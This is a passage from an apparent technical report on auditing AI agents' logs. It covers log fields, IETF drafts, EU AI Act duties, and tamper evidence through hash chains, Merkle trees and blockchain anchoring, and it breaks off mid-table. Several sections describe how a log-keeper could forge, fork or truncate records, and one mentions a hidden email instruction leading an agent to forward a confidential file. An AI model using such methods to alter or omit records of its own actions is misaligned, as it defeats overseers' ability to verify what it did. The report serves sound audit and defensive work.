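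Auditors can also mistake a missing field for a violation. In the same case, the agent's log entry for another email has no grant reference and no correlation identifier, the shared label used to match entries across logs. The firm had also lost the server's log for that hour in a storage migration. Zhao classifies the email as undecidable because a grant may have existed even though no record of it survives. The auditor should report the lost log separately, as a record-keeping failure.

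A field may also be present but prove less than its name suggests. For a third email, the agent's chat interface recorded a confirmation under a user's account, but the server's log, which is complete for the relevant period, has no matching grant. The email therefore broke the policy, even though a hasty reader of the agent's log would have taken the confirmation for an approval.

Zhao advises writing down four things before anyone looks at a log: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed to decide whether the policy was followed and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. The statement "A person approves every external email" specifies almost none of these. An operator that fills in the four items when it installs the agent will learn which fields the log needs while it can still record them.

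### How existing tools compare

Nian and colleagues rated whether 11 earlier works address each of their five dimensions directly, partly or not at all, judging from the works' published descriptions. The works are three safety benchmarks, two systems that block agent actions, one survey of monitoring tools, two general audit frameworks and three proposals for holding agents or their makers accountable.

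None of the 11 works covers all five dimensions, and only two protect their records against tampering. The two blocking systems keep an agent's history in memory but don't save a lasting audit record. The work with the strongest integrity protection keeps a hash-chained log of model lifecycle events, such as the start of fine-tuning and the completion of deployment, but has no events for tool calls or retries.

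The ratings are the researchers' own judgment, and they gave full marks only to their own framework. The ratings also cover mostly research papers, so they provide little information about commercial products. Amazon's example CloudTrail entry for a call through its own MCP server, for instance, includes the exact parameters and the response.

Their other evidence is more indirect. A scanner that members of the same group built reported 617 security findings in six well-known open-source agent projects. It rated 269 of them critical and placed 134 in its highest confidence tier. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted input from the model without checking it. Nian and colleagues argue that projects with such basic flaws are unlikely to produce trustworthy logs. That is plausible, but the scanner didn't measure log fields. The count of 617 may also be too high. When the group ran a later version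 of the scanner on OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant, automatic triage classified 615 of 680 findings as likely false positives. Most of those came from OpenClaw's deliberately permissive plugin design, so the false-positive rate may not apply to the other six projects.

Detailed logging can be fast, so speed is not a good reason to leave fields out of a record. The group's pre-execution firewall adds only milliseconds to a call, and it records the tool's name, the full arguments, the output, the time and the policy decision for every call it intercepts. It also distinguishes between blocked, pending and approved calls. The firewall is weakest on attribution, since it records the immediate caller but not everyone who delegated the task.

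### Two IETF drafts

Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the open standards body that produces most of the internet's core protocols. A draft is not binding and expires after six months unless someone renews it. When a working group adopts a draft, it agrees to develop it without endorsing the text as correct.

One draft that bears on agent logs has reached that stage. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, describe how agents can use existing internet standards to prove who they are and obtain permissions. A working group adopted the draft, and in September replaced it with a successor called AIMS, short for AI Identity Management System. The July text, which the IETF (2026) hosts, requires at least these seven items in an audit log:

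- the agent's authenticated identifier
- the user or system that delegated the task, if there is one
- the resource or tool
- the action requested and the authorization decision
- the time and a correlation identifier
- any risk assessment that influenced the decision
- any later withdrawal of permission, and its cause

Zhao also counts seven items in AIMS and points out that they don't include the arguments that determine an action's effect, such as an email's recipient. A log could therefore meet the minimum by recording only that the agent asked to send an email and got permission. Guidance from OWASP, a software security organisation, calls for logging such arguments. AIMS probably omits them because it is meant to manage identity and permissions. Even for permissions, according to Munoz (2026) in *WIMSE Authorization Evidence*, the earlier draft defines no signed record of the authorization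 decision, so an auditor may have to trust whoever wrote the log about what was decided.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a format specifically for audit logs. It is an individual submission, and its first version was not assigned to any of the IETF's publication streams. The August version has 12 mandatory fields, one of which shows whether the recorder wrote the entry before, during or after the action. If a policy check refuses an action, the recorder must write the entry before the action would have run. For high-risk systems, any action that changes something outside the agent needs two entries, one for the authorization and one for the outcome. A log in this format would have recorded the blocked first email in the customer-service agent example.

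| Field | AIMS, in its July text | *Agent Audit Trail* |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Authenticated identifier | Identifier and software version |
| User who delegated the task | Required, if there is one | No field |
| Tool | Required | Required for tool calls |
| Arguments | Not required | Fingerprint only |
| Result of the action | Not required | Outcome, plus a fingerprint of the tool's response |
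| Permission | Authorization decision | Outcome can be "denied" or "escalated"; reasons optional |
| Order of events | Time and correlation identifier | Time, session, previous entry, and whether written before or after the action |

An operator following either draft to the letter would miss something that the other requires.

To protect privacy, Sharif's format bars raw inputs and outputs from the log and stores a tool call's arguments only as a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the arguments change. If an agent sends an email, an auditor who already has a copy can compute its hash and confirm that the agent sent exactly that email. But the hash doesn't reveal the recipient, so the auditor can't use the log alone to check a rule against sending files outside the company. Operators may keep the raw data in a separate system and link it to the log, so in practice the log's usefulness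 depends on that system.

Sharif also overstates the privacy benefit by claiming that nobody can recover the content from its hash. This is true of long, unpredictable text, but many tools take short arguments. If an agent's call contains only a customer number, anyone with the log can hash every possible number until one matches. Hashing short arguments can therefore leave an honest auditor unable to read the entry while giving the customer little protection from someone determined to recover the data. Storing readable arguments under strict access controls, as OpenTelemetry suggests for sensitive content, seems better.

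### When several agents or people share an account

Logs usually identify an actor by its account, but several people and programs may use the same account. At Zhao's law firm, the mail gateway shows four external emails with attachments from the agent's account, but the agent's log shows only three, and the server has no grant for the fourth. If the agent sent it, the agent broke the policy. But a person could have used the account, so Zhao treats the email as undecidable until another field, such as an identifier for the program that connected to the gateway, shows who sent it. Investigators have the same problem with coding agents that call Amazon's services with a developer's own credentials.

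Delegation makes attribution harder even when every account has a single user. Nian and colleagues describe a case in which agent A gives a task to agent B. B runs a third-party add-on, which calls an outside service that returns sensitive data. The log records B's call, but not that A started the task or that B chose the add-on during the run. Their attribution metric counts an action as complete only if the record leads from the immediate caller back to whoever began the task, so this action would fail. A second metric gives credit for the part of the chain the auditor can recover.

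*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the parties whose authority may be involved: the human user, the operator, the main agent, any sub-agents, and the tool or service at the end. It also separates the path of authority from the path of information. Suppose an agent reads an email that contains a hidden instruction, and then forwards a confidential file. The agent used its user's authority, but the instruction came from a stranger. If the log contains only the account name, the user appears responsible. To show where the instruction came from, the log must record what the agent read before it acted as well as whose permission it used.

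One straightforward remedy is to record the agent and the user in separate fields, as the July predecessor of AIMS requires. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) builds on AIMS for platforms that run many agents for one customer, and gives each agent an identifier that the platform never reassigns. If a platform reused identifiers, an old log entry could point to an agent that didn't exist at the time. In May, Kuehlewind and Birkholz submitted a broader audit architecture to the IETF, in which every participant writes its own records and passes along shared context so that an auditor can connect the user's intent, the delegation, the permission and the action. All the participants must cooperate for this to work, which is a lot to expect when they work for different companies.

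### What EU law requires

The best-known legal duty to log what AI systems do is Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to spotting risks, monitoring the system after release and overseeing its operation. The article lists what the logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places: the period of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who checked the result. Providers of other high-risk systems must work out which events serve those purposes. Zhao observes that Article 12 doesn't name the records that would settle a particular claim about an agent, or who should write them.

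Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop a system or put it on the market under their name, to keep the automatically generated logs that are under their control. They must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other law says otherwise. Article 26 gives the same duty to deployers, the Act's word for what this report calls operators. A company that discovers in August that its agent leaked data in January may find that everyone involved has lawfully deleted the logs. Sharif's format recommends 12 months for high-risk systems, to allow for slow investigations.

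These duties have not yet taken effect. An amendment of July 2026 set the start at 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement. For AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices and machinery, they start on 2 August 2028. Sharif's draft places the six-month minimum in Article 12 and still gives August 2026 as the start date, although it is dated a month after the amendment, so it is not a reliable source for operators' legal deadlines.

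Many agents will remain outside these rules, because whether a system is high-risk depends on its use. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally qualify, while a coding agent that backs up customer records normally would not. The backup could expose just as much personal data, but other laws, mainly on data protection, would have to cover it.

None of the three articles mentions tamper evidence or requires an outside party to keep the logs. Articles 19 and 26 leave them with the companies whose conduct the logs may later have to prove. An ordinary editable file on the operator's own server could satisfy the articles' wording, although the Act's separate cybersecurity requirements may push careful companies to do more.

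### Technical standards and voluntary principles

Two logging standards may supply the detail that Article 12 lacks. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, entered its final ballot stage on 28 August 2026. The European committees CEN and CENELEC are preparing prEN 18229-1, the logging part of a framework for trustworthy AI, and in late September its status was "under approval". The European text could matter more in practice, because companies that follow a standard the EU has formally recognised as supporting the Act are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers.

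Zhao and co-authors could not obtain the text of prEN 18229-1 or ISO/IEC 24970, so whether the standards require tamper evidence or an independent keeper is unsettled, at least in the research literature. Sharif's draft claims to meet the "record integrity requirements" of prEN 18229-1, but it is poor evidence of what either standard contains, because it describes prEN 18229-1 as a standard on transparency and ISO/IEC 24970 as one on life-cycle processes.

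Voluntary guidance on agents goes further than the law on what a record should contain. It accompanies a consensus on AI safety research that followed a May 2026 meeting in Singapore and involved more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including AI developers and government safety institutes. One of the guidance's ten principles is auditability, which means that authorised parties should be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both during a run and afterwards. Developers should log inputs, tool calls, parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning traces, and give users a way to inspect what an agent did for them. Operators should protect the logs and make tampering evident. When several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them should keep their audit trails coherent.

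This list includes the parameters that AIMS leaves out, as well as reasoning traces, which an outside recorder can capture only to the extent that the provider releases them. The guidance describes regulators and standards bodies as converging on trails that are automatic, tamper-evident and comprehensive. This overstates the convergence in the EU, where Article 12 requires automatic recording but not tamper evidence.

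| Text | Standing | Tamper evidence | Independent keeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIMS, in its July text | Working-group draft | Required, by any method | Not required |
| *Agent Audit Trail* | Individual draft | Hash chain required; signatures optional | Recommended for agents with stronger identity checks, but only independent of the agent |
| Kuehlewind and Birkholz's architecture | Individual draft | Optional assurances about content and origin | Optional |
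| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Law, with duties from December 2027 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | In final ballot stage in September | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| prEN 18229-1 | Under approval in September | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| Singapore principles | Voluntary | Recommended | Not required |

*Agent Audit Trail* comes closest to requiring an independent keeper of the log, but it uses "independent" more loosely than an auditor would. Sharif recommends that a gateway or similar component write the log, arguing that it has no incentive to omit or alter entries. That is true when the concern is tampering by the agent, but an operator who runs the gateway and faces a lawsuit does have such an incentive.

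## How a log is made tamper-evident

An operator facing a lawsuit could delete the line in its agent's log that hurts its case. If the log is an ordinary text file, the remaining lines will look normal. Cryptography can't prevent the deletion, but it can let someone else detect it if they have one short number from the original log that the operator can't change.

### Tamper-evident, tamper-resistant and tamper-proof

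A log is tamper-evident if someone who checks it can tell whether anyone has altered it. It is tamper-resistant if altering it is difficult, for example because few people can log in to the server. It would be tamper-proof if nobody could alter it, and no log on a computer its owner controls meets that standard. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) accept that a log may be unable to resist insiders who can subvert the logging system, and they aim to guarantee that tampering is detected instead.

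Even specialists use "tamper-proof" loosely. Kelsey and Schneier (1999), in *Minimizing Bandwidth for Remote Access to Cryptographically Protected Audit Logs*, call their logs "tamperproof", although the design they build on only detects tampering after the fact. An auditor who reads the term in a vendor's brochure should ask who would notice a change to the log, and how.

Someone also has to check the log. If its operators know that nobody will ever check a certain entry, they can change it without being caught, so Crosby and Wallach argue that a log without frequent auditing isn't tamper-evident.

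### Chaining the entries

The basic tool is the cryptographic hash, the short fingerprint that Sharif's format uses to hide a tool call's arguments. A common hash function, SHA-256, turns an input of any length into a 32-byte hash. The same input always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same hash.

In a hash chain, each entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it. Here is a chain of three entries from a customer-support agent, with invented four-character fingerprints in place of real ones:

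```
entry  time      action                           previous
1      14:02:07  look up customer 1182            0000
2      14:02:09  export the whole customer table  7c1e
3      14:02:15  email the file to the user       b94a
```

Entry 2 contains the fingerprint of entry 1, which is 7c1e. Entry 3 contains the fingerprint of entry 2, which is b94a. The fingerprint of entry 3 is 20d7, which doesn't appear in the log yet because there is no fourth entry.

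Suppose someone changes entry 2 to "look up customer 1183" to hide the export. The fingerprint of entry 2 is now e305, but entry 3 still contains b94a. Anyone who recomputes the chain will find the mismatch.

Suppose they instead change the email recipient recorded in entry 3. The entry's fingerprint changes too, but no later entry contains the old fingerprint, so the chain still passes verification.

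A more careful forger changes entry 2 and then replaces b94a with e305 in entry 3. The log is consistent again and no longer shows the export. Rebuilding a chain this way requires no secret, and a computer can do it for a million entries within minutes.

An outsider who had recorded 20d7, the fingerprint of the newest entry, before the tampering could detect all of these changes. That fingerprint depends on entry 3, which contains the fingerprint of entry 2, and so on back to the start.

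| Change | Chain alone | Chain, with 20d7 held outside |
|---|---|---|
| Edit entry 2 | Caught | Caught |
| Edit entry 3 | Missed | Caught |
| Edit entry 2 and recompute the chain | Missed | Caught |
| Delete entry 3 | Missed | Caught |

A hash chain alone does not protect a log from someone who controls it. *BioFirewall* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) describes a program that screens AI-generated plans for editing genomes and keeps a hash-chained log of its decisions. The paper acknowledges that an administrator could shorten the log or rewrite it from any point, because the administrator controls both the log and the software that checks it. Shortening is especially hard to detect, since the first part of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. The software can check a log against a fingerprint and an entry count kept elsewhere, but users must find somewhere to keep them.

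In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for checking agents' permissions on a separate machine, each log entry stores its own fingerprint and the previous entry's. This exposes an edit to the last entry unless the forger also recomputes that entry's fingerprint. The system's designers likewise say that only an outside copy of the newest fingerprint would reveal a rewrite of the whole table.

### Signatures, and who holds the key

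A digital signature is created from the data being signed and a private key that the signer keeps secret. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signer signed exactly that data. If a recorder signs its entries, an agent that can edit the log file but doesn't have the key can no longer rebuild the chain convincingly.

An operator that holds the signing key can still alter the log and sign it again. Figuera (2026) surveyed projects that issue signed receipts for agents' actions in *Notarized Agents*, and found that in most of them the key belongs to the agent, its platform or a proxy that the operator runs. Such a signature is useful against the operator only when someone else already has a signed copy, because the operator then can't deny having written it.

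AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity* describes an optional CloudTrail feature that computes a hash of every log file. Each hour, CloudTrail lists the new hashes in a digest file, adds the previous digest's signature and signs the file. Amazon keeps the private key, so a customer who edits a log file can't sign a new digest to match.

Even with the feature turned on, somebody has to run the validation to check anything. A customer can also interrupt the chain of digests by switching validation off and on again. AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure* says this produces a new starting digest whose references to the previous one are empty. There may be an innocent reason, but an auditor who finds a second starting digest should ask what happened in between.

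### What no log can protect after a break-in

In 1990, Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed chains of timestamps, which link records by their fingerprints. Timestamping services later published fingerprints in newspapers because printed copies are hard to recall and replace. Schneier and Kelsey's *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999) applied the idea of linked records to logs on machines that an attacker might take over. An earlier version, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, sets out the method in detail.

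The logging machine starts by sharing a secret key with a trusted machine elsewhere. For each new entry it then does the following:

1. It adds the entry to a hash chain.
2. It uses the current key to compute a keyed fingerprint of the chain, which nobody can produce without that key.
3. It replaces the key with the key's own hash and destroys the old one.

An attacker who breaks in after entry 500 finds only the key for entry 501. Hashes can't be run backwards, so the attacker can't work out the earlier keys or forge the earlier entries. The trusted machine still has the original key and can derive all the others from it, so it will detect any changes the next time it receives the log.

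Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that once attackers control the machine, they can make it write whatever they want, and no security measure can protect the entries it makes from then on. Cryptography also can't prevent deletion, which requires hardware that can't erase, such as a write-once disk or a printer. And their scheme is unnecessary if the machine has a fast, reliable and secure connection to a trusted one, because it should then send each entry there immediately.

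Suppose a recorder keeps a plain hash chain and deposits its newest fingerprint with an outsider every ten minutes, most recently at 14:00. If an attacker takes over the recorder at 14:07, any change to the entries up to 14:00 can be detected. The attacker can rewrite the entries from 14:00 to 14:07 without detection, although Schneier and Kelsey's changing keys would have protected them. After 14:07, the attacker can record false entries with correct fingerprints.

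This limit is more serious when the operator is the suspect, because an operator that runs the recorder has controlled it since the first entry, so no entries can be assumed honest. Lodging fingerprints outside the operator's control can prove that its account hasn't changed since a certain time, but the account may have been false from the start. An operator that lodges fingerprints every minute has only a minute to invent an entry, which is hard to do well before anyone knows there will be a dispute, while one that lodges them once a month has plenty of time.

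### Merkle trees

A hash chain is slow to check. To prove that one entry belongs to a log, the log's keeper has to supply every fingerprint between that entry and the newest one. For a random entry in a log of 80 million, that averages 40 million fingerprints, or 800 megabytes, according to Crosby and Wallach. Their method needed about 3 kilobytes to prove the same thing.

It relies on a Merkle tree, which combines fingerprints in pairs until only one is left. This example with seven entries comes from Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013), in *Certificate Transparency*:

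```
                  root
               /        \
            k              l
          /   \          /  \
        g       h       i    \
       / \     / \     / \    |
      a   b   c   d   e   f   j
entry 1   2   3   4   5   6   7
```

The letters a to f and j stand for the fingerprints of the entries. Above them, g is the fingerprint of a and b joined together, k is the fingerprint of g and h, and the root is the fingerprint of k and l.

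An auditor who holds only the root wants to confirm that entry 4 is in the log. The log's keeper sends entry 4 and three fingerprints: c, g and l. The auditor computes d from the entry, h from c and d, k from g and h, and the root from k and l. If the result matches the stored root, entry 4 is in the log exactly as shown, and the auditor doesn't need to see any other entries.

Each level of the tree adds one fingerprint to the proof, so a proof for a log of N entries needs about log2(N) fingerprints. That is 10 for a thousand entries, 20 for a million and 27 for 80 million.

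The tree can also prove that a log has only grown. When this log had four entries, its root was k. An auditor who kept k needs only l from the log's keeper to check that k and l together give the new root. If they do, the first four entries are unchanged.

Laurie and colleagues designed their logs for website certificates, the digital documents browsers use to check that they have reached the real site. In 2011, attackers had broken into certificate companies and obtained false certificates. The logging system, Certificate Transparency, puts certificates in public logs, where site owners can look for any they didn't request. Google's Chrome browser has required all new certificates to be logged since 2018, so these trees have had years of heavy use. *Right to History* (2026) adapts the same structure to record AI agents' actions.

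### Two valid histories

A correct tree may not be the only one. An operator could keep two logs, one with the customer export and one without, and show the first to its insurer and the second to the customer. Both logs would pass every check. This is called a fork, or equivocation, and it can be detected only by comparing the two roots.

Crosby and Wallach suggest that auditors exchange the roots they have received, or that the log's keeper publish each root where everyone will see the same one. In Figuera's design, independent witnesses countersign each root, so an operator that wants to present a second history needs the witnesses to sign that as well.

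Anchoring means storing a root or a chain's newest fingerprint with an outside party or on a public ledger. The anchor needn't contain anything confidential, since a fingerprint of a long log is meaningless to anyone who doesn't have the log. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), which proposes anchoring records of agents' messages and approvals, recommends keeping sensitive content off public ledgers for this reason.

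### The Agent Flight Recorder

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, September 2026) is the most complete test of these techniques on agent logs. The researchers built a recorder in about 1,500 lines of Python and measured what each layer of protection adds.

The recorder saves each action as an event with eight fields:

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Intent | The tool and arguments that the model proposed |
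| Policy evaluation | The rules that checked the proposal, their verdicts and the policy version |
| Human approval | Who approved the action, when, and the prompt they saw |
| Execution | The exact command or call that ran |
| Effects | The result, the change to any data, or the error |
| Context provenance | The documents and earlier results the agent used, and whether it was working in a test or a live environment |
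| Code provenance | Fingerprints of the agent's software, tool wrappers and add-ons |
| Delegation provenance | Which agent requested the action, the matching entry in that agent's log, and how much authority it passed on |

This would fill most of the gaps in the IETF drafts. Because intent and execution are recorded separately, an auditor can also see whether the harness changed a call after the model made it. Bindschaedler and colleagues deliberately leave out the model's reasoning because its form varies between models, it may contain private or proprietary material, and a provider's contract may forbid storing it. They also recommend a cryptographic signature in the approval field, since without one the approver's name is just text that the recorder received.

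The recorder writes each event in a fixed binary format, because the same data must always produce the same bytes. In JSON, the usual text format for logs, two programs can write the same number differently or put the same fields in a different order, and the fingerprints would then differ even though nobody had tampered with the log.

It then chains the events and groups them into epochs, of 100 events in the main tests. The events of epoch t form a Merkle tree with root M_t, and the recorder links each epoch to the one before:

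```
R_t = H(M_t || R_{t-1})
```

H is the hash function, and || means joining two pieces of data end to end. The first epoch has no predecessor, so its formula uses 32 zero bytes instead. The recorder sends only R_t, the epoch root, and a reference to the previous root to a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain together. If someone removes epoch 5 from the log, the root of epoch 6 no longer matches the one computed from the remaining log.

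### Showing an auditor three events out of a thousand

An operator may be willing to prove what its agent did in one case without revealing everything else it did that day. The Agent Flight Recorder therefore encrypts the full content of each event and stores it separately from the chain, which holds only a fingerprint of the content and basic details such as the tool's name and the time.

Each event is encrypted with its own key, which is derived from a key for its epoch, which is in turn derived from a master secret. If an auditor is investigating three events out of a thousand, the operator hands over three keys, which can't decrypt the other 997 events. The auditor decrypts the three events, checks that their fingerprints match the chain and follows the Merkle proofs up to the anchored roots.

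In a similar design from the 1990s by Schneier and Kelsey, the trusted machine gave a reviewer keys only for the types of entry the reviewer was allowed to read. In the newer design, the operator decides what to disclose, so the scheme works only if the operator cooperates. If a court orders the operator to hand over an epoch key instead, all 100 events in that epoch become readable.

Encryption also helps when the law requires a company to erase personal data, since removing a whole entry would break the chain. *aiAuthZ* deletes the encrypted content but keeps the entry, and adds another entry to record the erasure. Its fingerprints don't cover the encrypted content itself, so the chain still verifies. In the Agent Flight Recorder, the operator has to delete the event's key and also destroy or replace the epoch key, because anyone with the epoch key can generate the event's key again. Bindschaedler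 and colleagues don't claim that this satisfies European data protection law, partly because the details left in the chain might still be linked to a person.

### What each layer caught

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested five configurations, each adding one layer to the one before. They generated logs of 10,000 artificial events and tampered with them at ten positions: the last two entries and eight others spread through the log.

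| Configuration | Edits caught | Deletions caught | Reordering caught | Forks caught | Median time per event | Bytes per event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain JSON log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20.3 µs | 272 |
| Eight fields in binary format | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6.0 µs | 476 |
| With hash chain | 90% | 90% | 100% | 0% | 48.2 µs | 477 |
| With Merkle trees | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 48.8 µs | 512 |
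| With anchoring | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 47.6 µs | 512 |

There were no false alarms. The 90% means that edits were detected at nine of ten positions and missed only at the last entry, as in the chain of three above. The figure is not an estimate of how often a chain would expose a real forger. A random edit to a 10,000-entry chain would almost never hit the last entry, so it would almost always be detected, but a forger who knew how chains work would edit the last entry or recompute everything after the edit.

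Merkle trees detected the change to the last entry because the recorder had already stored that entry's fingerprint when it closed the epoch. A forger who controls the machine could also replace the stored fingerprints and roots, creating a second consistent history, called a fork. Only anchoring detected forks. The first four configurations therefore give an operator little protection against its own administrators.

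The paper gives 48 microseconds and 512 bytes as the system's overhead per event, but its own table shows that these totals include plain logging, which takes 20 microseconds and 272 bytes by itself. The system therefore adds about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes. Either time is negligible beside a tool call that takes a second. Closing an epoch and preparing the anchor takes around 30 milliseconds, but this happens only once every 100 events, and a working system could do it in the background.

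The cost of anchoring depends on how often the recorder does it. Bindschaedler and colleagues ran 100 anchoring transactions on a test network and used the measured computation to project prices for 100,000 events, on Ethereum itself and on a cheaper "layer-2" network that runs on top of it:

| Events per anchor | Longest unanchored period, at one event per second | Ethereum | Layer-2 network |
|---|---|---|---|
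| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

The dollar amounts will change with fees and the price of ether, which the calculation sets at $2,500. If the cost stays near $2.30, it is no reason to anchor rarely. The time column is less reassuring, because agents work in bursts. If an agent takes 40 actions and stops, a recorder that anchors only after 100 leaves those 40 unanchored until the next job, so it should also anchor on a timer.

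### Searching the record

Bindschaedler and colleagues also tested whether an investigator could find things in the log. They staged three incidents and compared keyword searches of the plain log with searches of the eight fields.

In the first incident, a malicious document led an agent to take a harmful action. A keyword search for the rule check on that action returned 79 results, of which one was correct. A search for whether another agent had delegated the action returned 13, again with one correct. Searching by field returned only the correct entry both times and answered all five of the investigators' questions without errors. In the second incident, an agent confused a test environment with a live one, and the keyword search returned one correct entry and one wrong one.

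These results are good evidence for structured fields but not for cryptography, since an ordinary database with the same eight fields should do as well. The comparison also favored the structured log, because the researchers planted the incidents, wrote the questions and chose a plain text log as the baseline.

The third incident was a dispute between two companies over whether an agent had permission to act. All five configurations recorded enough information to settle it, but only the anchored one let a neutral person check the record without relying on either company's key or server.

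### How far to trust the results

Most of the tests used artificial events on one computer. The researchers also replayed five real runs of a coding agent, and the extra time stayed small, at about 14 microseconds per event. But those runs contained only 38 events in total, and none were approvals or delegations. The tampering and search tests were each run once, and nobody has yet compared the system with a working alternative such as signed digests.

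Anchoring preserves only a 32-byte fingerprint of the log. If the operator deletes the log, the blockchain still shows that it existed, but nobody can read its contents, so somebody has to keep a copy on another machine. An outside copy is also the remedy when an attacker cuts entries off the end of the log before the recorder has anchored them.

An operator could delay anchoring its log to the blockchain while it decides what to record, so someone has to check that anchors arrive on time. If the blockchain is unavailable, the agent keeps running and the unanchored period grows. The recorder also can't log an action that never reaches it. Bindschaedler and colleagues propose reducing this problem in future with hardware that proves which software is running.

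### Choosing an anchor

Bindschaedler and colleagues compare a public blockchain with three other anchors, each of which requires trust in somebody different.

The simplest way to make a log tamper-evident is to sign a digest of it. The digest's value as evidence depends on who holds the signing key. Amazon holds the key for its hourly digests, which are good evidence in a dispute between an Amazon customer and that customer's clients because Amazon has little reason to take sides, but much weaker evidence when Amazon is a party.

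A timestamp authority receives a fingerprint of the log, adds the time and signs both. The signature proves that the log existed by that time, as long as the authority's clock is accurate and its key is secure. This is enough to establish that a record is older than a dispute, but an operator can still have several different logs stamped in advance and later produce only the one that suits it.

A transparency log like Certificate Transparency's makes this harder, because everyone can see the same ordered list of roots. The parties have to agree on a log beforehand and trust its keeper, or at least trust that some of its witnesses are honest. The log's clock can also help if a thief steals a signing key and backdates a record to before the theft. Figuera would go by the time the record entered the log and ignore the date written in it.

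A public blockchain needs no chosen intermediary, and anyone who has the record and its proof can check it. Bindschaedler and colleagues go slightly too far in concluding that it is the only one of the four that requires no agreement in advance, because a verifier still has to know which blockchain account belongs to the operator's recorder. The paper leaves it to the operator to publish this separately. An operator with two accounts could anchor a different history in each and wait until a dispute had begun to announce which account was official. The parties should therefore at least write the account into their contract.

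| Anchor | Whom one must trust | When it is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Signed digest | Whoever holds the signing key | Both sides accept the signer as neutral |
| Timestamp authority | The authority's clock and key | The only question is whether the record existed by a certain date |
| Transparency log | The log's keeper, or enough of its witnesses | Both sides agreed on the log in advance |
| Public blockchain | The network, to keep running and not reverse old entries | The sides share no intermediary but have fixed the recorder's account |

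Two companies that regularly do business with each other may not need any of these, because each can send the other its newest fingerprint every hour and keep the ones it receives. Schneier and Kelsey proposed a similar scheme for groups of machines. The machines would record one another's fingerprints in their own logs, so a forger would have to alter several logs at once.

Whichever anchor a log uses, its signatures may need replacing sooner than most operators planned. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the algorithms, but said the newer US standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, are unaffected and there is no immediate threat to the public. Two days earlier, the US standards agency NIST had said it would reassess how long older algorithms remain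 adequate. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* lists RSA and elliptic-curve signatures among the older algorithms that a powerful quantum computer would break. CloudTrail uses RSA for its digests, and Ethereum uses elliptic-curve signatures.

If forging a signature became practical, someone could produce a false digest with last year's date. A fingerprint that many people stored last year would still expose the forgery, because it doesn't depend on a signature. Operators with old signed logs can take new fingerprints of them now, while the old signatures can still be trusted, and anchor those fingerprints under the newer standards.

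### When write-once storage is enough

Many operators only want to know what their own agent did. They don't expect to convince a court or a customer, and they have no reason to deceive themselves. They worry that the agent, an intruder or a single employee might alter the log. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain and write-once storage sufficient for this kind of internal audit.

Write-once storage accepts new files but does not allow old ones to be changed or deleted, usually for a fixed period. Cloud companies sell it as "object lock". Its clear advantage over anchoring is that it preserves the log itself. If an intruder wipes the recorder's disk, the operator can still read what happened, whereas an anchor would only let them prove that something is missing. Write-once storage also requires no blockchain fees or outside authority.

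The protection depends on the product and its administrators. Much write-once storage consists of ordinary disks with software that blocks changes, so a person with full privileges or physical access may be able to bypass the software. Crosby and Wallach made the same complaint about the commercial appliances of 2009, which were secure only if they worked correctly. An operator should at least keep the storage under a separate account that neither the agent nor the people who run it can administer.

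An outsider has less reason to be satisfied, since the operator chose the storage, holds the administrator's password and decides which files go in. The operator can start anchoring the stored log later if a dispute becomes likely, but the anchors will be evidence only of what the log contained on the day anchoring began.

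## Why an unaltered log can still be incomplete

Hash chains, anchors and write-once storage establish a log's integrity, which means that nobody has changed, removed or reordered the recorded entries. They don't show that the log is complete, which would mean that every relevant action has an entry. If an agent sends an email and nothing writes an entry for it, the log still passes every check. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly leave completeness out of the goals of their Agent Flight Recorder.

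Financial auditors check that a recorded sale happened by looking for evidence outside the books. Checking that the books include every sale is a separate test, in which they start from an outside record, such as a customer's confirmation, and look for the sale in the books. Zhao points out that by default there is no outside record to compare with an agent's log, because the agent's own software writes the log and nothing else records each action.

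### Two histories with the same log

Zhao turns this into a proof, which starts from a model of who writes what:

- The audited party is the agent together with the team that runs it. It writes its own records and may sign them. It may leave out an action, but it never records one that it didn't take.
- An independent writer, such as a mail gateway that another team runs, accurately records whatever passes through it. The audited party can't alter or forge these records.
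- A complete record holds every event of its kind for its period.

An auditor judges a claim, such as "every email the agent sent had a valid grant", by applying a rule to the records. A grant is a logged permission from the firm's authorization server. The rule can return "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable". The rule is sound if it never returns "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one.

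Now compare two possible histories of the same month:

| | First history | Second history |
|---|---|---|
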